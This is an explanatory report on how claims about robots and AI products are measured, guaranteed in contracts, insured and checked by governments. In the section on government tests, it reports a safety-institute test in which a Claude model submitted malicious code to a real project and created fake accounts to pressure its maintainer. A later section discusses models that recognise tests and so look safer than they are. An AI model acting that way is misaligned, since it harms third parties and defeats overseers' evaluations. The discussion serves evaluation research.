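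RoboArena collected 612 such comparisons of seven models. To check the ranking, the testers also ran the five models left out of each comparison on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this exhaustive ranking much more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the exhaustive ranking used RoboArena's own tasks and scenes. But those scenes were far more varied than a single laboratory's, and a buyer of a general-purpose robot should want that variety.

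Results from RoboColosseum, the largest of these projects, show that a robot can rank high without being useful. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They tested five specialised robot models and three general AI systems, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

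MolmoAct2 ranked first among the specialised models in all six task categories, from picking up objects to using tools, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its attempts, depending on the category. A vendor could truthfully advertise the ranking without mentioning that the model usually fails. No system did better than 13% in any category. Success fell from 31% on the tasks that testers rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

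Blinding also can't remove every advantage. For two of the robot types, the specialised models trained on data released with MolmoAct2, and that data may have suited MolmoAct2 best. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, which developed the MolmoAct models.

Those results are for tasks the robots had not been specifically trained for. Factory robots usually are trained for their job, so a second part of the study is more relevant to them. Each specialised model learned from 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times. Success rates rose sharply, with the best model averaging 94% over five tasks with a two-armed robot and 84% with a single research-grade arm. Even a 94% success rate would mean a failure about every 22 minutes at BMW's cycle time.

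Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. After the same amount of training, one model opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker pen in its holder. Another put the pen away 88% of the time but never opened the drawer. Rankings also changed from one type of robot to another, so a buyer can't assume that the best model on a tabletop arm will also be the best on a humanoid.

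No model completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid, a Unitree G1. After 25 straight failures on a task, the true success rate could still be about 11%, but that is too low for a useful product. The models' progress scores, which give credit for intermediate steps such as grasping an object, averaged 13% to 23%. Researchers need these scores to distinguish a near miss from a robot that never moves. Buyers should ask whether an advertised percentage is a progress score, because a partly finished task, such as a half-loaded welding fixture, is no use to them.

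These findings don't contradict BMW's. The study didn't include Figure's robots or software, and Figure spent months preparing its robot for one job in one place. But the findings suggest that success in that job is weak evidence of how well the robot would do a different one.

### What the standard tests measure

Industrial robots have had standard tests for decades. ISO 9283, an international standard from 1998, measures how precisely a robot arm moves. A tester sends the arm to the same points 30 times while it carries its rated load, and records where it stops. Accuracy is the distance between the point the tester specified and the average of the points the arm reached. Repeatability describes the scatter around that average:

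repeatability = average distance from the average point + 3 × standard deviation of those distances.

If an arm's stopping points are a mean distance of 0.02 mm from their average position, and those distances have a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, its repeatability is 0.05 mm. For a welding arm that follows the same programmed path all day, repeatability is close to a measure of how well it will do the job, because the parts are always in the same place and an arm that returns to the right point will hit them.

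A general-purpose robot has to find the part first, and ISO 9283 doesn't test whether it can see an object, grasp it or notice that it has dropped it. For RoboChallenge, Yakefu and colleagues looked for arms that could repeat a movement to within about a millimetre, yet the best model failed more than half the time. Most of those failures probably came from the model choosing the wrong movement, because the arms could reach the right place.

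Tests from NIST and the standards organisation ASTM International come closer to real work. NIST designed boards on which a robot inserts pegs, meshes gears, tightens nuts and plugs in connectors, while a tester records whether it succeeds and how long it takes. ASTM has methods for testing how well mobile factory robots navigate and dock, and how well rescue robots cross ramps and rubble. In the rescue tests, a person usually drives the robot remotely, so the result depends on the operator's skill as well as the machine.

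All of these tests are easy to repeat because the task is fixed and public, but this also means a developer can train a robot on the test itself, as with a public software benchmark. The tests leave out much of what makers of general-purpose robots promise: handling unfamiliar objects, following spoken instructions and recovering from mistakes, and keeping this up for a whole shift.

The older measurements are still useful for ruling robots out. Figure's robot had to place parts within 5 mm, and an arm that can't return to the same point within that distance will fail whatever its software. A robot that passes still needs testing on the buyer's own parts. Five ten-hour shifts at 84 seconds per cycle give about 2,140 cycles, and if none fails, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.14%. The buyer can also make payment depend on such a run by writing a throughput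 guarantee into the contract.

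## Acceptance tests and performance guarantees in contracts

For decades, buyers of industrial machinery have written acceptance tests into their contracts. A system must pass these performance tests before the buyer pays in full. Some AI companies now sell software on similar terms, though success is harder to define for software than for a machine that moves boxes.

### From the vendor's factory to the final payment

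A large automated system usually goes through two tests before regular use. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), an international standard for sites such as chemical plants and waterworks, defines both. In the factory acceptance test, typically at the vendor's site, the parties check the system against its specification before it ships. In the site acceptance test, they check that the vendor has installed it correctly at the buyer's site. Neither definition requires the system to run at full output for weeks.

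During the ramp-up period that follows, staff learn to use the system and the vendor fixes early faults. FEM's *Standards of the acceptance and availability of installations with storage/retrieval machines* (1989), from the European trade federation for materials-handling equipment, allows for lower performance in this period and advises measuring availability only after it ends. It also lets a buyer accept an installation that has not yet shown its full performance. A buyer who makes the last payment at that point loses its best means of getting the remaining faults fixed.

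The contract may guarantee hourly throughput, availability (another name for uptime), or both. It may also fix the damages for a shortfall in advance.

### A good test and a bad month

Factories often combine speed, stoppages and errors in one figure:

overall equipment effectiveness = availability × performance × quality.

Here availability is running time divided by scheduled time, performance is output while running divided by the output at the rated speed over the same time, and quality is the share of output that is correct.

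Suppose a vendor guarantees that a warehouse system will deliver 300 bins an hour to the people who pack orders. In a two-hour test it delivers 610 correct bins, or 305 an hour, and passes. The following month has 400 scheduled hours. The system breaks down 40 times for an hour each, so its availability is 360/400 = 90%. In the 360 running hours it delivers 97,200 bins instead of 108,000, because of short jams and awkward orders, so its performance is 90%. Of those bins, 98% are the right ones. Its overall effectiveness is

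0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 79.4%,

or 238 correct bins per scheduled hour.

The vendor could have passed the two-hour test without cheating, because a system that averages one breakdown every nine running hours has about an 80% chance of running for two hours without one.

If the contract measures throughput over the month, the system falls 20.6% short. Suppose the vendor owes 0.5% of the price for each 1% of missing throughput, up to a limit of 10%. On a $5 million system, it would owe the maximum, $500,000. But if the vendor could have charged only $4 million with an accurate figure of 238 bins, it still gains $500,000 by exaggerating. A guarantee discourages false claims only when the damages exceed what the vendor gains by making them.

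### How the conditions decide the result

Even over a long period, the result depends on which stoppages count. FEM gives the example of a warehouse with six storage cranes over an eight-hour day. Its faults last 129 minutes in total, but each one counts only in proportion to how much of the warehouse it stops, so a 12-minute fault on one crane counts as 2 minutes. One of the six transport vehicles is also out of action for 30 minutes, which counts only if the other five can't do all the work.

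| How the faults count | Minutes lost | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault as a full stoppage | 129 | 73.1% |
| By share of the warehouse, all six vehicles needed | 43 | 91.0% |
| By share of the warehouse, one vehicle spare | 38 | 92.1% |

The first row is too strict, because the other five cranes keep working when one stops. The other two rows can be too lenient if urgent orders need goods from the blocked aisle. VDI's *Reliability for intralogistics* (2012), a German guideline, instead uses waiting times or lead times, which are closer to what a warehouse's customers notice.

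FEM's rules also exclude faults the machine corrects itself, and they allow a deduction for time lost because staff were unready or unqualified. The deduction is reasonable in principle, since a vendor can't control the buyer's staffing, but it also gives the vendor a reason to blame the staff. Under a companion standard (FEM, 2016), the user and supplier decide together which stoppages are the supplier's responsibility, so no third party settles the matter unless they go to court or arbitration.

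The US Postal Service and Northrop Grumman argued over such conditions for years. In 2007 Northrop agreed to build 102 machines for sorting catalogues and flyers, at a fixed price of $874 million, before it had finished the design. *Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation v. The United States* (Bruggink, 2022), the judge's account of the dispute, describes the first acceptance test, in late 2008. The machine sorted fewer than 13,000 pieces an hour, short of the required 16,500, and spent more time jammed or under maintenance than running. Northrop's test leader testified that staff had fed it mail of the wrong size and weight. On some days there was also too little mail to keep it busy. The contract set no minimum volume for the test and provided no way to correct for low volume.

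The parties then changed the conditions. For an interim test in 2009, they lowered the target to 14,500 pieces and "normalized" the measured rate to allow for low volumes, and the Postal Service gave conditional approval. Northrop later proposed cutting the availability requirement from 95% to 67% and not counting jams caused by operators as downtime. In the final test, in August 2010, the machine still missed its targets for availability and mail damage, but the Postal Service accepted it unconditionally, so acceptance alone overstated how well it worked.

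A more recent dispute was about how many robots had to be working. Accelerate360 ordered an automated warehouse system from Bastian Solutions, which bought the storage equipment and its robots from Attabotics. The order listed 50 robots. Accelerate360 expected to use them all at once, but Bastian and Attabotics regarded 15 as spares. In July 2022 they ran availability tests with 35 and 45 robots and declared that the system had passed. Accelerate360 considered the tests failures, cancelled the project and sued Bastian, which in turn sued Attabotics.

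The US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's ruling in *Bastian Solutions, LLC v. Attabotics, Inc* (2025) shows how little the parties had settled in advance. One contract document called for an appendix with pass and fail criteria, but nobody could produce an agreed version. The judge had to work out which test applied from emails and the companies' behaviour, and concluded that the system had passed because 35 robots were enough. Bastian argued that the system could never have worked with more robots, but this did not change the outcome.

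Attabotics had also broken a promise to supply a newer type of robot, but Bastian recovered nothing for this because it hadn't shown what the breach cost. If the contract had fixed the damages in advance, Bastian wouldn't have needed to show this. The judge still held Attabotics liable for more than $9 million of Bastian's settlement costs, because it hadn't defended Bastian against the customer's lawsuit, which their contract required it to do.

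Many buyers don't write their own acceptance tests. Bastian Solutions says on its blog that it creates an acceptance plan when the customer has none. Such a buyer should at least have someone independent read the plan before signing.

### Paying for AI by the result

Vendors of some customer-service agents, including Fin, charge for each case the agent resolves. The buyer pays nothing when the agent plainly fails, so an exaggerated resolution rate poses much less risk. But someone has to judge whether a customer's problem has gone away, which is less clear-cut than counting bins in a warehouse.

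At a hypothetical price of $1 per resolution, the Fin customer who reread its own tickets would have paid $16 for 7 solved problems, or $2.29 each. The vendor earns more if a customer's silence counts as a resolution, and if the agent concentrates on easy questions that customers might have answered from a help page. The buyer can also cheat by letting the agent do most of the work and having staff send the final reply.

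A random audit would limit both kinds of gaming. Suppose the vendor bills for 2,000 cases in a month, and a reviewer chosen by both sides reads a random sample of 200. If 30% of those were not resolved, the vendor refunds 30% of the bill. The 95% interval is about 24% to 36%, which is precise enough for a monthly invoice, and the sampling errors should largely even out over a year.

### Cognition's productivity guarantee

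Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in June 2026 by guaranteeing a productivity claim. In *AI should earn its keep*, Wu (2026) promises that if Devin delivers less engineering value than a customer pays for, the company will cover the gap with usage credits worth up to $10 million. The offer is for large customers who meet certain technical and engagement requirements, according to Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*.

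Cognition measures the value with its own AI system. *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), published by Cognition, describes the method. After each Devin session, an AI agent first assesses whether the work was useful. If Devin proposed code changes, the work counts only if the customer adopted at least one of them. The agent then estimates how long an engineer with the right expertise would have needed to produce the same result. The estimate excludes Devin's detours and anything the user had already worked out, such as a plan.

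These raw estimates were too low compared with what users reported, so Cognition converts them with the formula

*h* = 2.28 × *m*^0.923,

where *m* is the raw estimate in hours and *h* the corrected one. A raw 3 hours becomes 6.3. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition values the total at a standard global hourly rate and compares it with what the customer has used.

To validate the system, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 sessions would have taken them without Devin. It used 25 sessions for development and 233 for testing. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimates and of the users' answers was 0.74, below METR's 0.83 for its transcript-based estimates. About half of Cognition's estimates were within a factor of two of the user's.

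That correlation is fairly strong, but it can't show whether the total is right. Doubling every estimate adds the same amount to each logarithm and leaves the correlation at 0.74. The total depends on the conversion formula, which depends on users' guesses, some given in interviews with Cognition. Random errors cancel over thousands of sessions, as Cognition points out, but a bias that users share, such as the developers' overconfidence in METR's first trial, does not.

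Cognition has left some margin for users overstating their times. The users' answers add up to 1.4 times the corrected estimates, so the estimated total would be too high only if users had overstated their times by more than 40%. The company also acknowledges that its figures don't account for bugs that surface later or measure whether the work was worth doing.

Cognition also describes no deduction for the time engineers spend instructing Devin and checking its work, which is a larger gap. A customer might use $1 million of Devin in a year and get credit for 12,000 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, those hours are worth $1.2 million, so Cognition owes nothing. But if engineers spent 3,000 hours supervising Devin, the net value is $900,000 and the customer is $100,000 short. The result also depends on the hourly rate, since an employer whose engineers cost $60 an hour would value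 even the full 12,000 hours at only $720,000.

An independent measurer could time the work instead of relying on users' guesses. It would draw 100 of Devin's completed tasks at random and give them to engineers who hadn't seen the solutions. If half of the estimates are within a factor of two, this sample would give the typical ratio of true to estimated time to within about 20%. At six hours per task and $100 an hour, the test would cost $60,000, which is small next to a guarantee worth millions. The measurer should also deduct supervision, use the customer's own labour costs, and keep the same version of the estimator all year.

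Even then, a customer who wins receives credits to use more of the product that fell short. Those credits cost Cognition less than their face value, which weakens the penalty. Still, Cognition has published its method and put money at stake on the result, which makes its claim easier to examine than an advertised percentage.

### Insurance against a weak model

A buyer who doubts that the vendor will pay can rely on an insurer instead. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers. These policies pay when a model performs below an agreed level, whereas liability insurance pays for harm to other people.

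The insurer first has to estimate how likely the model is to miss that level. This requires test results on cases like the buyer's, a record of how performance has changed over time, and an agreement on what happens when the vendor updates the model. Suppose a policy pays $1 million if a model makes errors in more than 5% of 10,000 cases, and the model was wrong on 4% of 500 test cases. Given the uncertainty in both samples, the chance of a payout is roughly 13%, so the insurer must charge at least $130,000. The same error rate on 5,000 test cases would lower the chance to about 0.2% and the minimum price to under $2,000. A vendor with a good model therefore has a reason to allow more testing.

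These figures assume that the buyer's cases resemble the test cases and that the model doesn't change. An insurer will charge extra if it doubts either assumption. It loses money if it relies on a test that overstates performance, so its judgment is more useful to a buyer than that of an auditor paid by the vendor. However, the insurer isn't strictly a third party, because it profits from the policy.

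### Why outsiders learn so little

Most of this evidence stays private. The failures at the Postal Service and Accelerate360 became public because the companies sued each other, and court cases are a poor sample of contracts because successful projects rarely lead to lawsuits. Arbitration reveals even less. *Why Did an Automated Manufacturing Machine Fail to Achieve Performance Requirements?*, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, describes an assembly line for shipping containers that missed its speed and quality targets in testing, but it names neither company. Buyers may also prefer not to publicize an expensive mistake. *How a Bad Automation Strategy Helped Push WIPTEC Into Insolvency*, from the trade site warehouseautomation.ca, says the industry has very few independent reviews of what worked and what failed.

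Before any test, a buyer can ask the vendor to guarantee its advertised figure over a full month of ordinary work. If the vendor advertises 300 bins an hour but will guarantee only 220, the buyer should plan its staffing around 220.

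## What government testing does and does not establish

A contract protects only the companies that sign it. Patients and pedestrians never agreed to its terms, so governments do some checking on their behalf. Vendors describe products as "approved", "certified" or "top-rated" after very different amounts of official work:

| Form of checking | What the government does | What the maker supplies |
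|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | Runs the product on its own data and publishes the scores | The product |
| Approval on the maker's evidence | Reads the evidence and decides whether to allow the product | Its own test results |
| Compulsory reporting | Collects and publishes reports of accidents | Reports of what went wrong after release |
| Conformity assessment | Writes the requirements and supervises the bodies that check them | Technical documents, and often the verdict as well |

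### Direct testing of face recognition

NIST tests face recognition software from any developer that submits it. The developer hands over a working copy, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer has never seen, such as visa pictures and images from border crossings.

In the verification test, the software compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. NIST sets a threshold that very few pairs of different people would pass, for example one pair in a million. It then measures how often the software wrongly rejects two photographs of the same person. Without the fixed threshold, a developer could reduce these rejections by having the software accept more pairs of different people.

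A separate identification test searches for one face in a large collection. If software with a false match rate of one in a million compared one face with 10 million others, it would wrongly match the photograph to about ten strangers. A good verification score is therefore weak evidence that software can pick a suspect out of a national database.

NIST publishes poor results as well as good ones. In its update of 23 January 2026, Entrust's software ranked 178th at matching visa photographs to border photographs, up from 289th for the previous version (Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*). The next update left the leaders largely unchanged, apart from a strong new entry from ROC (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had achieved "top performance"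 in the identification test. Anyone can check such a claim in NIST's tables. A developer also can't withdraw after seeing its score, which LexisNexis did for most parts of the law firms' first study.

Because NIST holds the software, it can also test things vendors would rather not advertise. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 report that covered nearly 200 algorithms and examined how accuracy differs between demographic groups. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the software could tell twins apart.

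The scores describe software, but how well a border gate works also depends on its camera, its lighting and the guard who deals with the people it rejects. The version on sale may differ from the one NIST tested. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, since a developer in a field of several hundred may climb many places by removing a few errors. A good result is also not an endorsement, since Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) warn in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* that naming a product does not imply a recommendation.

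### Approval on the maker's own evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely tests medical AI itself. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale. FDA reviewers examine the maker's studies and can ask for more data or refuse clearance. Clearance therefore means officials found the evidence adequate, and a hospital can't treat it as a second measurement of the device's performance.

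The comparator is also an older device, which may not be very good. Suppose a program finds 92% of fractures and the regulator treats a new product as equivalent if it falls short by no more than 2 percentage points. If each new product is compared only with the one before it, the fifth new product could find only 82%. Reviewers can prevent this by also setting a minimum accuracy.

Utah has gone further by letting AI systems make some prescribing decisions while it is still gathering evidence about them. In January 2026 it announced a 12-month pilot in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure is less impressive if physicians approve nearly every renewal. If they approve 97%, for example, a program that approved every request would match them 97%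 of the time. The share of unsafe renewals that the system refuses would be a more useful measure.

A second pilot, approved in October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review prescriptions for patients 101 to 500 after they are issued, then check a weekly sample.

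If testers find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. If they find none in 500, that limit falls to 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

Published accounts of the Doctronic pilot differ on how physicians check its renewals. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes physicians verifying the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%.

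The difference matters because the pilot covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A total of 250 patients would average only one or two per drug, while 250 renewals per class would test the less common drugs much better. The later 10% sample can easily miss rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals will include about ten dangerous ones, and the sample has a 35% chance of missing them all (0.9¹⁰).

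Physicians who see the AI's proposal first may also agree with it too readily. The state could test for this by having them decide some cases before they see the proposal.

These checks cover only safety. They do not test the suggestion in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the system could lighten clinicians' workload.

### Crash reports and Waymo's 82%

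Waymo says its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Outsiders can check much of this claim. A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and the road safety agency NHTSA publishes the reports. Waymo (2025) provides downloadable files of its miles in each city, its human benchmarks and its crashes, with each crash labelled by its federal report number.

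An outsider can look for crashes that appear in the federal reports but are missing from Waymo's list. The next step is to multiply the human crash rate in each city by Waymo's miles there, which gives the number of crashes that human drivers would have had. Then

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes / expected human crashes).

The miles Waymo lists for its five cities total 271.3 million. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers over that distance, an 82% reduction. This implies about 1,026 expected crashes (841/0.82) and about 185 actual ones, or 3.8 per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

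Waymo's claim of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries is based on much less data. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, that implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

Waymo supplies the mileage figures, but an error in them would matter little. If the company had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 80%. The human benchmark is harder to establish. Police never hear about some minor human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so an analyst must either estimate the missing crashes or compare only the types that people normally report. Even if the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo's benchmark, the reduction would be 73%. The claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes is therefore much more secure than the exact figure.

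According to Waymo (2026), the comparison is with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. Some of those drivers are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many drive old cars. This comparison is suitable for predicting how crashes would change if Waymo replaced a typical mix of traffic. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car should expect a smaller difference. Waymo (2023) itself pointed out that a fair comparison has to account for road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation.

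Waymo's data hub has described its benchmark as one for surface streets (Waymo), so comparisons with it are weak evidence about freeway safety. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If so, these incidents do not appear in its count of injury crashes.

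Recalls can reveal faults of this kind before anyone is injured. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one of the faults still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A car can crash much less often than people do and still make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so the recalls are consistent with the 82% figure, but they show why a single average isn't enough. A fix also changes the software, so most of the 270 million miles were driven with earlier versions.

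### Who certifies AI and robots in the European Union

Conformity assessment is the legal procedure for showing that a product meets required standards. In the European Union, the maker or a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state, usually carries out this assessment rather than government officials.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For most uses on its high-risk list, makers assess their own systems. Biometrics is the exception, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. A maker of biometric systems can certify its own product if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. Otherwise, an outside assessor called a notified body must assess the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use it, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

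Very few of those standards exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Unless the others are published in time, makers of biometric systems will have to have an outside body check their systems.

Robots come under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which always requires a notified body to assess six categories of product. Two of them involve AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. A learned vision system that stops a robot arm when a person approaches might need this outside assessment. A robot that uses machine learning only to decide how to grip a box, and relies on conventional sensors to protect people, generally would not need one.

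The rule is unclear about the first robot because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the much more common systems that learn during development and then stay fixed. Intertek sells testing services and would benefit from the broader reading, but the term really is ambiguous.

The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules in 2026, and older guides give dates that are now wrong. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July, and the current text of the Machinery Regulation, the position is:

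| Product | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | The maker if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI for hiring, education and the other high-risk uses listed in the AI Act | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices, lifts and certain other regulated products | Whoever that product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
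| Machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving AI | An outside body | 20 January 2027 |
| Most other machines | The maker | 20 January 2027 |

The same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes. High-risk AI already on the market when the AI Act's rules start to apply is also mostly exempt from them until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

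Even where the law requires an outside body to assess a product, the maker chooses and pays that body. Private auditors in Gujarat worked under the same arrangement when they reported false emissions figures. To limit this problem, the Machinery Regulation forbids tying assessors' pay to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results, but the organisation that employs them still depends on repeat business from makers.

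### Why the rules rarely cover productivity

A robot's CE mark is the maker's declaration that the product meets EU requirements, and it does not show how many parts the robot moves in an hour. The 2026 amendment makes this limit explicit for AI by stating that a system intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation" does not perform a safety function. Such a system can still count as a safety component under the AI Act if its failure would endanger people.

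Governments have good reasons to put safety ahead of productivity. A company that buys a slow robot loses its own money and can refuse to pay, but a worker whom the robot injures had no say in the contract. Productivity also depends heavily on the customer. Firms' use of Microsoft's office assistant varied so widely that no official figure for time saved could have applied to all of them. A government can sensibly ban a machine that crushes fingers, but it has little reason to ban one that saves 5% of staff time instead of the advertised 40%, and it can leave that exaggeration to false advertising law.

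The rules do cover some capability claims. US law requires medical devices to be effective as well as safe, and the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions. A buyer of hiring software will then have a specific figure to test, although the maker will usually have produced it.

### Government tests of frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, test the most advanced AI models, mainly for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. When a company keeps its model private, the institutes depend on the company to grant access before release or to switch off safeguards. They need no such permission for a model that anyone can download.

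The American centre tested downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, running them on its own servers. Its report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Official tests rarely measure value for money, and this one mattered because DeepSeek was known for low prices. The centre had no ties to DeepSeek, but it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology.

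The British institute has published results unfavourable to vendors. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October 2026, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and run it without its cyber safeguards, so the test showed what the model might do but not how often customers would see such behaviour.

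Much less is known about the tests the US government now arranges before models are released. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before they come out. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that companies now face licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

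Buyers can't treat a model's release as evidence that it passed any government test. They don't know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing, or whether the company changed the model afterwards. Officials have good reason to keep dangerous test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and contaminate the test. But they could still say which version they tested, describe the method, and summarize the results.

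### Products that recognise a test

Even an accurate official measurement is misleading if the product behaves differently during the test. The best-known case is Volkswagen's diesel cars. US regulators measured emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stayed almost still. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs like these and turned on the full emission controls. On ordinary roads the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars, and the US government made the deception public in 2015.

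A maker can also tune a product to a known test without any such trick, as robot developers can with the standard tests. NIST makes tuning harder in its face recognition tests by keeping the photographs secret and limiting the number of attempts.

A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because it may infer from an artificial scenario that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was under evaluation. When the British institute replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. This could mean that the newer models are safer or that they are better at recognising tests.

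A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.6 × 5% = 3%. If a newer model behaves the same way but recognises 80% of them, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, even though the newer model is just as likely to do harm in real use.

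But recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In another part of the replay, the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked just as often. So a belief that nobody could be hurt probably doesn't explain the attacks.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and separately analyse the runs in which a model's output mentions being tested, but a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Checking a random sample of the model's real work is the closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads, which requires access to customers' data. Waymo's crash reports avoid the problem because they come from ordinary journeys, although they are available only after a crash.

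## Legal penalties for claims that cannot be supported

Most AI products go on sale without any official having tested them, so legal checks on vendors' claims mostly come afterwards. A buyer with a well-written contract can sue if the product falls short of what the vendor promised. Other people depend on consumer-protection agencies, which act for customers, and on securities regulators, which act for investors. Both kinds of agency can demand internal records that outside testers rarely see.

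### The duty to have evidence first

Under US advertising law, a claim can be deceptive even if nobody proves it false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national consumer-protection agency, expects a seller to have a "reasonable basis" before making an objective claim, which is one that a test could confirm or refute, such as "98% accurate". A seller who advertises that "independent tests show" something must have those tests. In other cases, the evidence needed depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

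The FTC therefore doesn't have to measure the product itself. It can ask which test the seller relied on, check when the seller ran it, and compare the test conditions with the claim. A vendor that advertises 90% accuracy and runs its first test a year later has broken the rule, even if the result is 92%. If the vendor tested carefully before making the claim, it may not have broken the rule even if the claim turned out to be wrong.

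It is less clear what counts as enough evidence for a claim about AI. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standards are still developing but will probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

Britain and New Zealand have similar rules. New Zealand's Fair Trading Act bans unsubstantiated claims whether or not they are false. The British advertising code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't fine the advertiser.

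Securities law covers what a company tells people who might buy its shares. A false or misleading statement breaks the law if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Some provisions apply to careless statements, while others require the regulator to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

Four US cases show how these rules work in practice:

| Product | Claim | What the authorities said | Outcome |
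|---|---|---|---|
| Workado's AI-text detector | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text | Order to stop unsupported claims |
| Presto's order-taking system | Over 95% of orders without "intervention" | People entered most or all of the orders | Order to stop violations, no fine |
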